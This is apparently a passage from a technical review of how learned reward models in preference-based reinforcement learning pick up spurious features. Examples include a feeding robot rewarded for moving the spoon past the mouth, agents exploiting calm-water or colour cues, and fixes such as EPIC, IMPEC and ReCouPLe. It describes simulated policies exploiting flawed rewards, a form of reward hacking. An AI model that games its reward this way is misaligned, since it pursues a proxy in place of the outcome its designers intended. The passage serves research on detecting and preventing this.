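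A reward can also rank finished policies correctly but be poor for training a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch. In HalfCheetah, giving the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons improved that policy, but new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons concentrated on good running and contained too little information about how to learn it. Blaming the optimiser alone for the HalfCheetah failure of Tien and colleagues is therefore a little too simple, although their comparisons covered a wide range of behaviour, so narrow comparisons may not be the cause either.

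### What the reward models had learned

In Feeding, the reward model had learned a signed distance instead of an absolute one. Let y be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along the front-to-back axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. If the spoon is off target only in this direction, the distance term of the true reward is −|y|. In most training runs, the spoon approached from the front, where −|y| and y are equal. At 30 cm in front of the mouth, both are −0.3. At 30 cm behind it, −|y| is again −0.3, but y is +0.3, which is higher than its value of 0 at the mouth. A reward model that has learned y will therefore give the robot more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth.

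Tien and colleagues found this with gradients, which Michaud and colleagues had already used to examine learned rewards. The gradient of the reward with respect to an input is the rate at which the reward changes when that input changes slightly. Tien and colleagues computed gradients at every step of a run by the finished policy. The slope of −|y| is +1 in front of the mouth and −1 behind it, so the gradient of a correct reward would change sign when the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward's gradient stayed positive almost throughout.

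In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. On held-out data, the reward model had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a spinning folded arm far above both. The true reward doesn't include angular velocity, but the training data contained slightly more high-reward states at high velocity, and the model learned from them to score higher velocities slightly higher.

That slight gradient would be easy to overlook on a map of gradients alone, so the researchers also plotted each input's range over the run. An input can change the reward by roughly its gradient times its range. In an invented example, the gradient is 3 for distance and 0.02 for angular velocity. If distance varies by 0.3 and velocity by 200, distance can change the reward by 0.9 and velocity by 4. Velocity had a very large range in the spinning runs, so the policy could earn more reward by spinning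 than by reaching.

The maps showed other errors in Reacher. The reward rose as the fingertip moved away from the target along one axis, and the model rewarded torque at the second joint instead of penalising it. In Itch Scratching, the model gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. That model also treated a signed distance as an absolute one.

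A gradient measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, but the robot's inputs can't change separately. The Feeding model receives the spoon's absolute position, its position relative to the mouth and the arm's joint angles, and all of these change when the spoon moves. The effect of moving the spoon on the reward is the sum of their contributions, so the others could in principle offset a positive gradient on relative position. In Feeding, the policy's behaviour and the high score it received make that unlikely. Where the behaviour is less obvious, a tester would do better to compute the reward for complete, consistent states with the spoon in different places.

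### Removing, hiding and mislabelling features

If irrelevant inputs cause the problem, removing them should improve the policy. Eight of the 13 numbers in Reacher's input (the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the angular velocities) have no effect on the true reward once the others are known. Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features from the reward model's input in stages and retrained each time. The policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Validation and test accuracy also improved, but only slightly, so the data contained some evidence that the distractors were irrelevant.

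This experiment changes what the reward model can learn, so it shows that the distractors contributed to the bad policies. It doesn't measure how much a trained policy relies on any one distractor.

Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, where the model misused the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The true reward depends on that position, and without it the model would have no direct measure of whether the spoon was near the mouth. The model got the form of that dependence wrong, so a list of relevant features would not have prevented the error. Such lists are useful when people can provide them, and Hwang and colleagues obtain similar information from the reasons people give for their choices.

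Hiding a relevant feature does more damage. When the researchers removed the food information from the Feeding reward model's input, the resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4% of runs, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant features. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs without the food information, because the simulator counted the food when computing the reward and the policy only had to find movements that produced a high reward. The reward model needed the food information because it had to compute the reward itself.

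The 97.3% in this experiment is far above the 60.3% in the main table, so the Feeding results evidently varied a lot between experiments. The 4% is well below both.

In Itch Scratching, a successful scratch requires contact at a new point and limited force, so the effect of each input depends on the others. More data, a larger network, error-free labels and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. They suspect that the network learned simple relationships that hold throughout a run and so missed the rule that combines several inputs.

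The study also varied the errors in the labels. The first simulated user chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always picking the better run, and the second gave less weight to the early part of each run. The third skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and the fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high in these experiments while the policies got much worse. With the first and third users, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data.

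The Bradley–Terry user mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs, so a low error rate was enough. In some experiments with noisy labels, adding comparisons lowered performance even though the error rate stayed the same.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Since accuracy was a poor guide, Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true one directly, using EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance Gleave and colleagues designed for this purpose. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because the same behaviour can be optimal under very different rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over a long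 run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the policy can't influence.

EPIC first removes any shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over the draws. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

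D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. EPIC is a pseudometric, so two rewards with different numerical values can have a distance of zero, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

Tien and colleagues computed the distance to the true reward on two distributions, the behaviour in the comparisons and the behaviour during reinforcement learning. The correlations in brackets follow from the formula for D.

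| Learned reward | Distance on the comparison data | Distance during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, all relevant features | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

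The larger network matched the true reward slightly better on the comparison data, but not at all on the states the policy later visited. A designer who chose between the two networks by their fit to the comparisons would have picked the wrong one. The paper reports the same reversal for noisy labels, but those correlations differ by only about 0.02, which is weak evidence with three seeds. When the researchers hid the food information, the learned reward was nearly uncorrelated with the true reward even on the comparison data, so EPIC would have revealed the problem before any policy training.

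Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the learned reward, but the limit depends on the choice of coverage distribution. It is proportional to a constant K, which must be at least the factor by which any transition is more common under the optimised policies than in the coverage distribution. If the policy often moves the spoon behind the head and the comparisons rarely include that movement, K is very large and the guarantee is nearly useless. There is no guarantee if the comparisons never include it.

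Later work found further weaknesses in EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's standardising step evaluates the reward model on transitions outside its training data, where its outputs are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss of true reward, relative to the range possible in the environment. EPIC also requires the true reward or a good substitute, so it is mainly a tool for benchmarks.

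### Keeping the policy near the data

In all these failures, the policy left the range of behaviour covered by the comparisons. To measure how far, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the comparisons from those of the finished policy. They used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Hiding the food information in Feeding raised the estimate from 4.7 to 45.7, and removing the distractors in Itch Scratching lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6.

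Tien and colleagues tried to reduce this divergence by penalising it in the reward, at four strengths from 0.01 to 10, but the policies got worse. They had trained the classifier beforehand and did not update it during reinforcement learning. Its training data did not cover new behaviour that emerged later, so the policy could exploit the penalty as well as the reward by finding behaviour that the classifier wrongly accepted as familiar.

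Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had more success with a classifier that they kept retraining alongside the policy. They penalized departures from a reasonable starting policy, both in the states the policy visits and in its actions. In a simulated insulin task with a faulty reward, the true score was −599 without a penalty, −73 for the starting policy and −48 with the penalty, close to the −43 from training on the true reward. Penalizing actions alone gave −75, because small changes in dosing can add up to very different glucose levels. These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, which would be hard to identify without the true reward. The faulty reward was also written by hand, so the result may not carry over to Feeding. A penalty also leaves the reward's error in place, so the spoon would still score higher behind the head, although the policy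 would be penalized more for moving it there.

Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's new behaviour as it appears. Tien and colleagues repeatedly took ten runs from the latest policy, labelled them against the old runs and each other, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this experiment as preliminary, but the result is still surprising because comparisons that include runs with the spoon behind the head should correct the reward.

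Relying on accuracy over a fixed set of pairs is a concern for language models too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks often measure reward model accuracy on responses unlike those the policy produces in training, so the estimate may be misleading.

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three recent reward models that score videos of physical robots against a written instruction. The models agreed with human evaluators on the order of 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl hit the bowl, and all three models kept raising its score as the lid approached the table. One of the models had learned from successful demonstrations to output the fraction of the task's time that had passed,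 which would explain why it scored steady movement well.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data and call on researchers to collect and publish more of them. They found that showing one model videos of real failures improved its agreement with people. The Feeding result suggests that adding failures is not always enough. The reward model's training data included plenty of bad behaviour, down to completely random movement, and it still favoured the back of the head. Correcting an error like this requires failures in which the correlate is present but the behaviour is bad, such as a spoon that has gone too far.

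### A proposed test of the feeding policy

Tien and colleagues examined the reward model's gradients and watched the policies act, but they never edited a policy's state to see how its choices changed. They have good evidence that the Feeding reward depends on signed distance, but it is unclear whether the policy does too. The policy may steer by the spoon's position relative to the mouth, or it may have learned a fixed sweep of the arm that happens to end behind the head. The arm's movement would look the same in either case from the usual starting position.

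Starting the spoon behind the head would distinguish them. This proposed test was not part of the study, but it has a precedent. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) trained a reward for balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their preferences required the pole to stay up and the cart to stay within part of the track. In the training runs the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the limit, so the learned reward had no clear limit on position. Policies still did well from the usual start near the centre, so Kalra and Brown moved the start to the edge of the permitted range to expose the fault.

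In the feeding test, the tester would start the spoon in front of the mouth in half the episodes and the same distance behind the mouth in the other half. The tester would record which way the spoon first moves and whether the food reaches the mouth.

| What the policy relies on | Spoon starts in front | Spoon starts behind the head |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance to the mouth | Moves to the mouth | Moves back around to the mouth |
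| Signed distance | Moves past the mouth | Moves further away |
| Neither: it repeats a fixed sweep | Moves past the mouth | Repeats the same joint movements, wherever they lead |

A competence check is essential here because the arm may not be able to get around the patient's head. The tester could train a separate policy on the true reward, with some episodes starting behind the head. If that policy feeds the patient from there, the task is possible. The ordinary true-reward policy would be less informative, since it may fail only because it has never practised from that side.

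Moving the arm also changes its joint angles, so the policy might be responding to those. To check, the tester can put the spoon behind the head by moving the person instead of the arm, which changes the head's position but not the joint angles. If the spoon moves further from the mouth after both edits, neither the joint angles nor the head's position alone is likely to explain it.

The reward model needs a separate test. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward by showing two short sequences of actions from the same state, with the score for each. The paper applies this method to a reward learned from demonstrations, but it would work equally well here. With the spoon behind the head, one sequence would bring it back to the mouth and the other move it further away. If the reward model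 scores the first higher but the policy does the second, the fault is in the policy. If the second scores higher and the policy does it, the policy is doing what it is rewarded for.

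## Gridworld tasks with planted misleading cues

Tien and colleagues had to work out after training which features their reward models had misused. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing a misleading feature in advance and building it into the task. Chen and colleagues did this in Confusing Minigrid, a set of six tasks. It is based on Minigrid, the Farama Foundation's library of small two-dimensional grid worlds. The agent moves from cell to cell to reach a goal, stand next to a door or pick up a key. The policies were trained on preferences that probably came from a program, since the researchers controlled how noisy the preferences were.

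The researchers fitted the reward model to recorded runs only, then used the finished model to train a policy for 500,000 steps. The runs came from an almost random policy, a partly trained one and an expert. Because serious failures are rare in real data, the researchers limited runs with low returns to 10% of the collection. The comparisons therefore contained few examples of bad behaviour that could have exposed the misleading cue.

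### Three kinds of cue

In the Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava tasks, the agent has to move to a goal cell and stay there. It also holds a glass of water and can observe the ripples, which appear when it moves and settle when it stops. In a good run the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, so calm water coincides with success. Lava adds a row of lava cells with a gap, and the agent loses a point for standing on lava. Dynamic Obstacles adds blocks that appear at random and may stop the agent in the wrong place, which gives the reward model some examples of calm water without success.

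In Lava-Position, Go to Door and Fetch, the cue holds in 90% of training configurations. The cue in Lava-Position is the goal's usual location. In Go to Door, each of the four walls has a door, and the target is usually the one in the upper wall. In Fetch, the agent has to pick up a key, which is usually yellow, and leave a distractor object, which is usually another colour. In the test, the goal can appear in other places, the target door can be in any wall, and the key and distractor are equally likely to be any colour.

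A planted cue makes a clean test because the experimenter knows the true reward, the misleading feature and how strongly the two are correlated. The agent's observations also include the type, position and colour of the special cells, so it has the information it needs to choose correctly.

The water tasks expose the fault without any change of environment. Calm water coincides with the goal only because of how the agent behaved in the recorded runs. The agent can calm the water in any cell by standing still. During reinforcement learning it will try this in many cells, and a reward model that has learned to score calm water highly will reward it in all of them. Chen and colleagues report that a standard preference-trained agent learned to stand still in a random cell, even though the training data included failed runs.

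This also helps locate the fault. Under a correct reward, an agent would earn nothing for standing still in the wrong cell, so reinforcement learning would discourage it. A policy that settles there anyway probably learned from a faulty reward.

The position and colour tasks are harder to interpret, because a policy trained in the usual configurations could learn to follow the cue even if the reward is correct. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse a mouse that learns from the true reward to find cheese, which is usually in the corner of a maze. They prove that training can produce a policy that always heads for the corner if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. If the cue and the goal conflict in only 10% of configurations and every success is worth the same, a policy that follows the cue gets at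 least 90% of the best possible return, so any training procedure that stops within 10% of the optimum could produce it.

The test in Fetch also breaks the correlation without reversing it, which makes the average return hard to interpret. Suppose the key and one distractor each take one of Minigrid's six colours at random. A yellow distractor then appears with a key of another colour in only 5 of 36 episodes. A policy that picks the yellow object, and guesses when both or neither are yellow, will get the key half the time, as will a policy that always guesses. Counting which object the agent takes when only the distractor is yellow would distinguish the two policies. Hwang and colleagues use colour swaps for this purpose with robot arms.

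### How IMPEC chooses and orders comparisons

The standard method uses its questions to compare random pairs of runs. Chen and colleagues propose IMPEC (Information-Guided Preference Chain), which uses some of its questions to rank a selected set of runs from best to worst. In the four simpler tasks, every method was limited to 300 questions, and IMPEC used 150 for random pairs and 150 for the ranking. In Lava-Position and Go to Door, the limit was 600, and IMPEC used 200 for the ranking.

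To select a run, IMPEC uses a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Drawing from this distribution gives several reward models that are all plausible given the answers so far. Each predicts where a candidate run would go in the ranking, and IMPEC selects the run for which the predictions differ most. If Pᵢ(k) is the probability that sampled model i gives to place k, P̄(k) is the average over the models and M is their number (10 in these experiments), the expected information gain is

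gain = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) log [Pᵢ(k) / P̄(k)]

In a hypothetical example, one sampled model rewards reaching the goal and another rewards calm water. The ranking has two places, top and bottom. For a run that stops in the wrong cell, the goal model gives the bottom place a probability of 0.9, while the water model gives the top place 0.9. The probabilities average 0.5 for each place, and the information gain is 0.53 bits. For a run that stops at the goal, both models give the top place 0.9, so the information gain is 0. IMPEC would therefore query the first run, which separates the two features.

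This works only if the sampled models disagree. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how selection by uncertainty can fail in image classifiers. A classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them will misclassify a water bird on land with high confidence, so a method that selects uncertain cases will not select that image. Similarly, if all ten of IMPEC's sampled models rewarded calm water, they would agree about the run that stops in the wrong cell, and the gain would be 0.

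Once IMPEC has selected a run, it uses the predicted reward to estimate a range of places for it in the ranking and asks the user to compare it with the runs at either end of that range. Further questions narrow down the place if necessary. Runs that the user considers equally good share a place. The ranking then implies how the new run compares with every other run in it. A full ranking of 30 runs, the maximum here, implies 435 pairwise comparisons, but an efficient sorting method needs only about 110 answers to produce it.

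The implied comparisons contain no new information from the user, but they give the network more training examples involving the selected runs. In Lava-Position, IMPEC ended with 791 distinct comparisons among 405 runs, and the standard method had 594 among 538. But if a wrong answer puts a run ten places too high, ten of the implied comparisons are wrong too. Chen and colleagues kept the noise low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it.

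Ties may also be useful. In the box example, a user who rates a large red box and a large blue box as equally good gives direct evidence that colour doesn't matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work showing that training on ties reduces reliance on spurious features overall, and adds a method for selecting which ties to use.

### Averages that describe none of the policies

The table gives the true return as mean ± standard deviation over five seeds. Pairwise information gain selects informative pairs but doesn't build a ranking. Volume removal selects pairs whose answers should rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The last column gives the p-value for the test of whether IMPEC's mean is higher than the standard method's.

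| Task | IMPEC | Standard method | Volume removal | Pairwise information gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 18.13 ± 2.15 | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 14.66 ± 8.41 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 11.78 ± 2.82 | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 4.06 ± 6.03 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 17.65 ± 1.97 | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 9.75 ± 9.39 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 7.21 ± 2.20 | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 4.66 ± 2.53 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 0.01 |
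| Fetch | 11.52 ± 1.17 | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 10.80 ± 1.51 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.67 ± 0.53 | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.68 ± 0.71 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 0.37 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to how often a run settles on the wrong feature. The standard deviations in the water tasks fit this explanation. For example, pairwise information gain had an average return of 7.33 ± 9.98 in Empty. Two runs with a return of 18.3, about IMPEC's average, and three that failed completely, with a return of 0, would give almost the same figures. In that case, no single policy would have had a return near 7.

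The standard method's result in Lava would fit three runs with returns of about 18 and two with returns of about −5. A negative return means the agent spent time standing on lava, which would be consistent with a reward for calm water, since the agent can stand still on lava too.

A mean return therefore combines the probability that a policy learns the intended feature with how well it performs after learning it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found the same problem in small language models trained on addition. Across hundreds of seeds, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that could not. The paper reports the share of runs above 20% accuracy separately from the average accuracy of those runs.

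Chen and colleagues made a similar count across 25 seeds, treating a run as failed if its final policy had an average return of 10 or less. IMPEC failed in 2 runs and the standard method in 6. Pairwise information gain, which is IMPEC without the ranking, also failed in 6. Selecting informative questions did not reduce failures by itself, as would be expected if the sampled models often agreed on the wrong feature.

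On Lava-Position, by contrast, the standard method's mean is only 3.51 with a standard deviation of 1.26, so all five runs did poorly. A policy that always goes to the usual location would produce this result, because it succeeds only when the goal is there. The average would then hide differences between episodes rather than between policies, and separating the test episodes by goal location would reveal them.

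### What seeds reveal about reliance

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the seed alone can determine which feature an agent follows. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, using the true reward and varying only the seed. They then tested each agent in 1,000 mazes with two other objects. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line, while others preferred the gem.

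A competence check measured how many steps each agent took to reach an object. Trained agents averaged about 4 steps and random agents averaged 96. Most agents in the green-line test still reached an object quickly, so those with opposite preferences were competently pursuing different objects.

Agreement between seeds is harder to interpret than disagreement. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem, though the training task was the same. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to how images store colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either. An agent that uses the red channel can also detect a red line, but the background textures affect how visible objects are in each channel. A large majority of seeds can therefore share a preference that comes from the image format, so their agreement doesn't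 mean they learned what the designer intended.

In preference-based training, random variation can come from the reward model as well as the policy. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models for language models had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if they had started from different pretraining seeds. To find the source of variation in Confusing Minigrid, a tester could train five reward models and then five policies on each. If all the policies trained on one reward model stand still in the wrong cell and all those trained on another reach the goal, the reward models explain the difference. If policies trained on the same reward model behave differently, reinforcement learning also contributes to the variation.

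### How much the results support

The statistical evidence for IMPEC is weak. Of 18 comparisons between the three active methods and the standard one, only IMPEC's result in Lava-Position has a p-value below 0.05, and about one in 20 comparisons would fall below that threshold by chance. For the failure counts, Chen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.082, while Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives 0.12. The 95% Wilson intervals for the failure rates are 2% to 25% for IMPEC and 11% to 43% for the standard method.

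However, IMPEC's mean was higher than the standard method's in all six tasks. If the methods were equally good and the tasks independent, that would happen one time in 64. This is some evidence of a real improvement, although the same researchers designed both the method and the benchmark.

More data also helped the standard method. It still had some failures with 900 comparisons, and the variation between its seeds fell to IMPEC's level only with 1,500, five times IMPEC's 300 questions. At most 10% of the recorded runs had low returns, so random sampling needed many comparisons to obtain the few that contradict the cue.

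Go to Door provides little evidence about reliance because every method had an average return between 1.55 and 1.68. If the target is equally likely to be in each wall, a policy that always went to the upper door would succeed a quarter of the time. If a success were worth about 18, as in Empty, that policy would average about 4.5, more than any method did, so following the cue may not be the main problem. A competence check with a policy trained on the true reward would show whether the task can be learned in 500,000 steps. Recording which door the agent approaches would then show whether it relies on the usual position.

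## The larger cube or the red cube

Hwang and colleagues completely reverse the link between the cue and the goal at test time, whereas the test conditions in Confusing Minigrid only broke it. They built four tasks in ManiSkill, a simulator for robot arms. Each has a large and a small cube on a table, one red and one blue, and the arm has to handle the larger one. In Pick it lifts the cube to a target, in Place it puts the cube in a bin, and in Push and Pull it moves the cube to a line. During training the larger cube is always red in Pick and Pull and always blue in Push and Place, and the test swaps the colours.

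A program generated the preferences by pairing a run in which the arm handled the larger cube with one in which it handled the smaller cube, and labelling the first as preferred. In one version, the reward model received numbers giving each cube's size, colour and position, the arm's joint readings and the target's location. The researchers shuffled the order of the two cubes in each episode so that a cube's place in the input couldn't serve as a cue. This version used 1,000 pairs of four-step clips per task. In the other version, the reward model received camera images, with 500 pairs of 64-step clips per task.

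The table gives the held-out accuracy of a standard reward model trained on one task at a time, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Larger cube in training | State, usual colours | State, swapped | Images, usual colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | red | 0.980 | 0.540 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| Pull | red | 1.000 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.053 |
| Push | blue | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.610 |
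| Place | blue | 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.460 |

### Reading accuracy on swapped pairs

Accuracy depends only on which run scores higher, not on how much higher. In the example with weights for size and colour, (4, 0) and (3, 1) would both rank every swapped pair correctly, and (1, 3) and (0, 4) would both rank all of them wrongly. So an accuracy near 1 shows that size outweighs colour, and an accuracy near 0 shows that colour outweighs size.

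Pull from images is the clearest failure. The reward model was wrong on about 19 out of 20 swapped pairs, whereas a model that had learned nothing would be wrong on half, so it must have used colour systematically. The result for Pick from images fits complete reliance on colour. Accuracy was 0.833 on the usual pairs and 0.167 on the swapped ones, so the model was wrong on swapped pairs as often as it was right on the usual ones, as a model that used only colour would be.

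The 0.540 for Pick from state inputs is ambiguous. The model had clearly learned something, since it scored 0.980 with the usual colours. It may give size and colour about equal weight, so that small details of the two runs decide which scores higher. It may also rely on size in some situations and colour in others. Or the models trained from the three seeds may have learned different things, because accuracies of 0.98, 0.62 and 0.02 would also average 0.54. Separate figures for each seed would help narrow down the explanations.

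In Push from state inputs, colour predicted every training label, yet accuracy barely fell when the colours were swapped. A perfect correlation therefore allows a reward model to rely on the wrong feature but doesn't guarantee that it will. The accuracy of 0.987 doesn't show that the model ignored colour, because weights of (3, 1) would perform as well. Comparing a red cube with a blue cube of equal size would reveal any remaining reliance on colour, since a model that ignores colour would have no consistent preference between them.

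The model may also have used a third cue, the arm's movements. For the state version, the researchers recorded runs from separate policies trained to handle the larger and the smaller cube. These policies may differ in speed or in how they approach a cube, so a reward model could identify the preferred policy by its movements, whatever the colours. The image version largely avoids this problem. According to *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop paper on the same method by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, a motion planner produced both runs with the same sequence of actions, and the runs differed only in which cube the arm moved and where that cube started.

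This may be one reason the image models did so much worse on swapped pairs. Colour is also easier to read from an image than size. But the two versions also differ in the number of pairs, the length of the clips and the type of network, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from using images.

In the image results, the tasks with a large red cube fell to 0.167 and 0.053, while those with a large blue cube fell only to 0.610 and 0.460. Red may have been the easier cue to learn, much as the image storage format affected which objects Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents preferred. However, each task had only one colour assignment, so the tasks themselves could also explain the difference. Training Pick again with a large blue cube would help separate the two explanations.

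### How ReCouPLe uses a stated reason

As a remedy, Hwang and colleagues propose asking the annotator for a reason as well as a choice. In the cube tasks, the reason is always "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe (Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning), trains the reward model so that this reason has to account for the preference.

The method represents runs and sentences as embeddings, lists of numbers of the same length. A language model converts the task description into the embedding θ and the reason into ψ. A second network, the only part that is trained, converts a run τ into φ(τ). The reward is the inner product φ(τ)·θ, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

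ReCouPLe then splits each run's embedding into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥(τ) = [φ(τ)·ψ / ‖ψ‖²] ψ

φ⊥(τ) = φ(τ) − φ∥(τ)

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Training combines three losses:

1. The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss computed from r∥ alone, so the part of the run that lies along the reason must predict the choice by itself.
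2. The consistency loss limits the influence of r⊥ and has two versions. ReCouPLe-EC penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two runs. ReCouPLe-IC only pushes the difference in r∥ to be larger than the difference in r⊥, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward.
3. The ratio loss penalises the model if r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of the reward's total magnitude. This stops the whole embedding from collapsing onto the reason.

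An invented example with two-number embeddings illustrates the first two losses. Let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose a reward model encodes colour in the second number, so that the run with the large red cube is (1, 4) and the one with the small blue cube is (1, 0). The rewards are 3.2 and 0.8, which gives the right choice a probability of 0.917, so an ordinary loss would be small. But r∥ is 0.8 for both runs, so the probability used in the reason loss is only 0.5, and the EC version adds a penalty of 2.4² = 5.76 for the difference in r⊥. If the embeddings change to (4, 1) and (1, 1), the rewards still differ by 2.4, but the whole difference now lies along the reason.

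These losses don't require the direction ψ to represent size. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, the network that embeds the runs could represent colour along ψ instead and satisfy all three losses equally well. Only training connects the words "the cube is larger" to the simulated cubes.

Combining tasks creates the connection to size. The same reason accompanies large red cubes in Pick and large blue ones in Place, so a direction that encoded only redness would predict the choices in one task and fail in the other. A standard model trained on both tasks can more easily fit the choices by giving redness a positive weight under the description of Pick and a negative weight under that of Place. ReCouPLe makes this harder because both tasks must share one direction. The network could still combine colour with signs of which task it is in, such as the presence of a bin, but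 that rule is more complicated than using size.

In every test with a planted colour cue, Hwang and colleagues train ReCouPLe on tasks with opposite colours. Their results therefore show that reasons help a model use contradictions between tasks, but not whether reasons would help in a single task without contradictions, as in the toy-box example. A useful control would replace the reason in every task with the same irrelevant sentence. If accuracy on swapped pairs stayed high, the model would have needed only a signal that the tasks shared a reason, not the content of that reason.

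One passage in the paper calls colour the causal feature and size the distractor. The task design, the labels and the reason all make size the intended feature, so the passage evidently swaps the two terms.

### Accuracy with reasons added

The next table gives accuracy on swapped pairs for models trained on all four tasks together, first from state inputs and then from images. RFP (Reason-Feature Preference), a simpler way to use reasons, adds a second score for how well each run matches the reason and trains that score to predict the choice, without separating the two parts of the reward.

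| Model (state / images) | Pick | Push | Place | Pull | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no reasons | 0.707 / 0.533 | 1.000 / 0.867 | 0.840 / 0.833 | 0.907 / 0.587 | 0.864 / 0.705 |
| RFP | 0.700 / 0.807 | 0.980 / 0.967 | 0.807 / 0.947 | 0.913 / 0.833 | 0.850 / 0.889 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.773 / 0.960 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.880 / 1.000 | 0.860 / 0.980 | 0.878 / 0.985 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.600 / 0.960 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.807 / 0.993 | 0.867 / 0.987 | 0.819 / 0.985 |

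With images, ReCouPLe nearly eliminates the errors, but more than half of the improvement comes from pooling the tasks. Separate standard models average 0.323 accuracy on swapped images, and one standard model trained on all four tasks averages 0.705 without reasons. Adding reasons raises the average to 0.889 with RFP and 0.985 with ReCouPLe. When the researchers pooled only Pick and Push, pooling alone did almost nothing, and accuracy on Pick stayed at 0.167. ReCouPLe-EC raised it to 0.707.

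With state inputs, the benefit is much smaller. ReCouPLe-EC averages 0.014 more than the standard pooled model, and ReCouPLe-IC averages less. In Pull, both versions do worse than the pooled model without reasons, and no better than a standard model trained on Pull alone. With three seeds, gaps this small may be due to chance. RFP scored 0.700 on Pull with the usual colours and 0.913 with the colours swapped, a difference that is hard to explain except as variation between runs.

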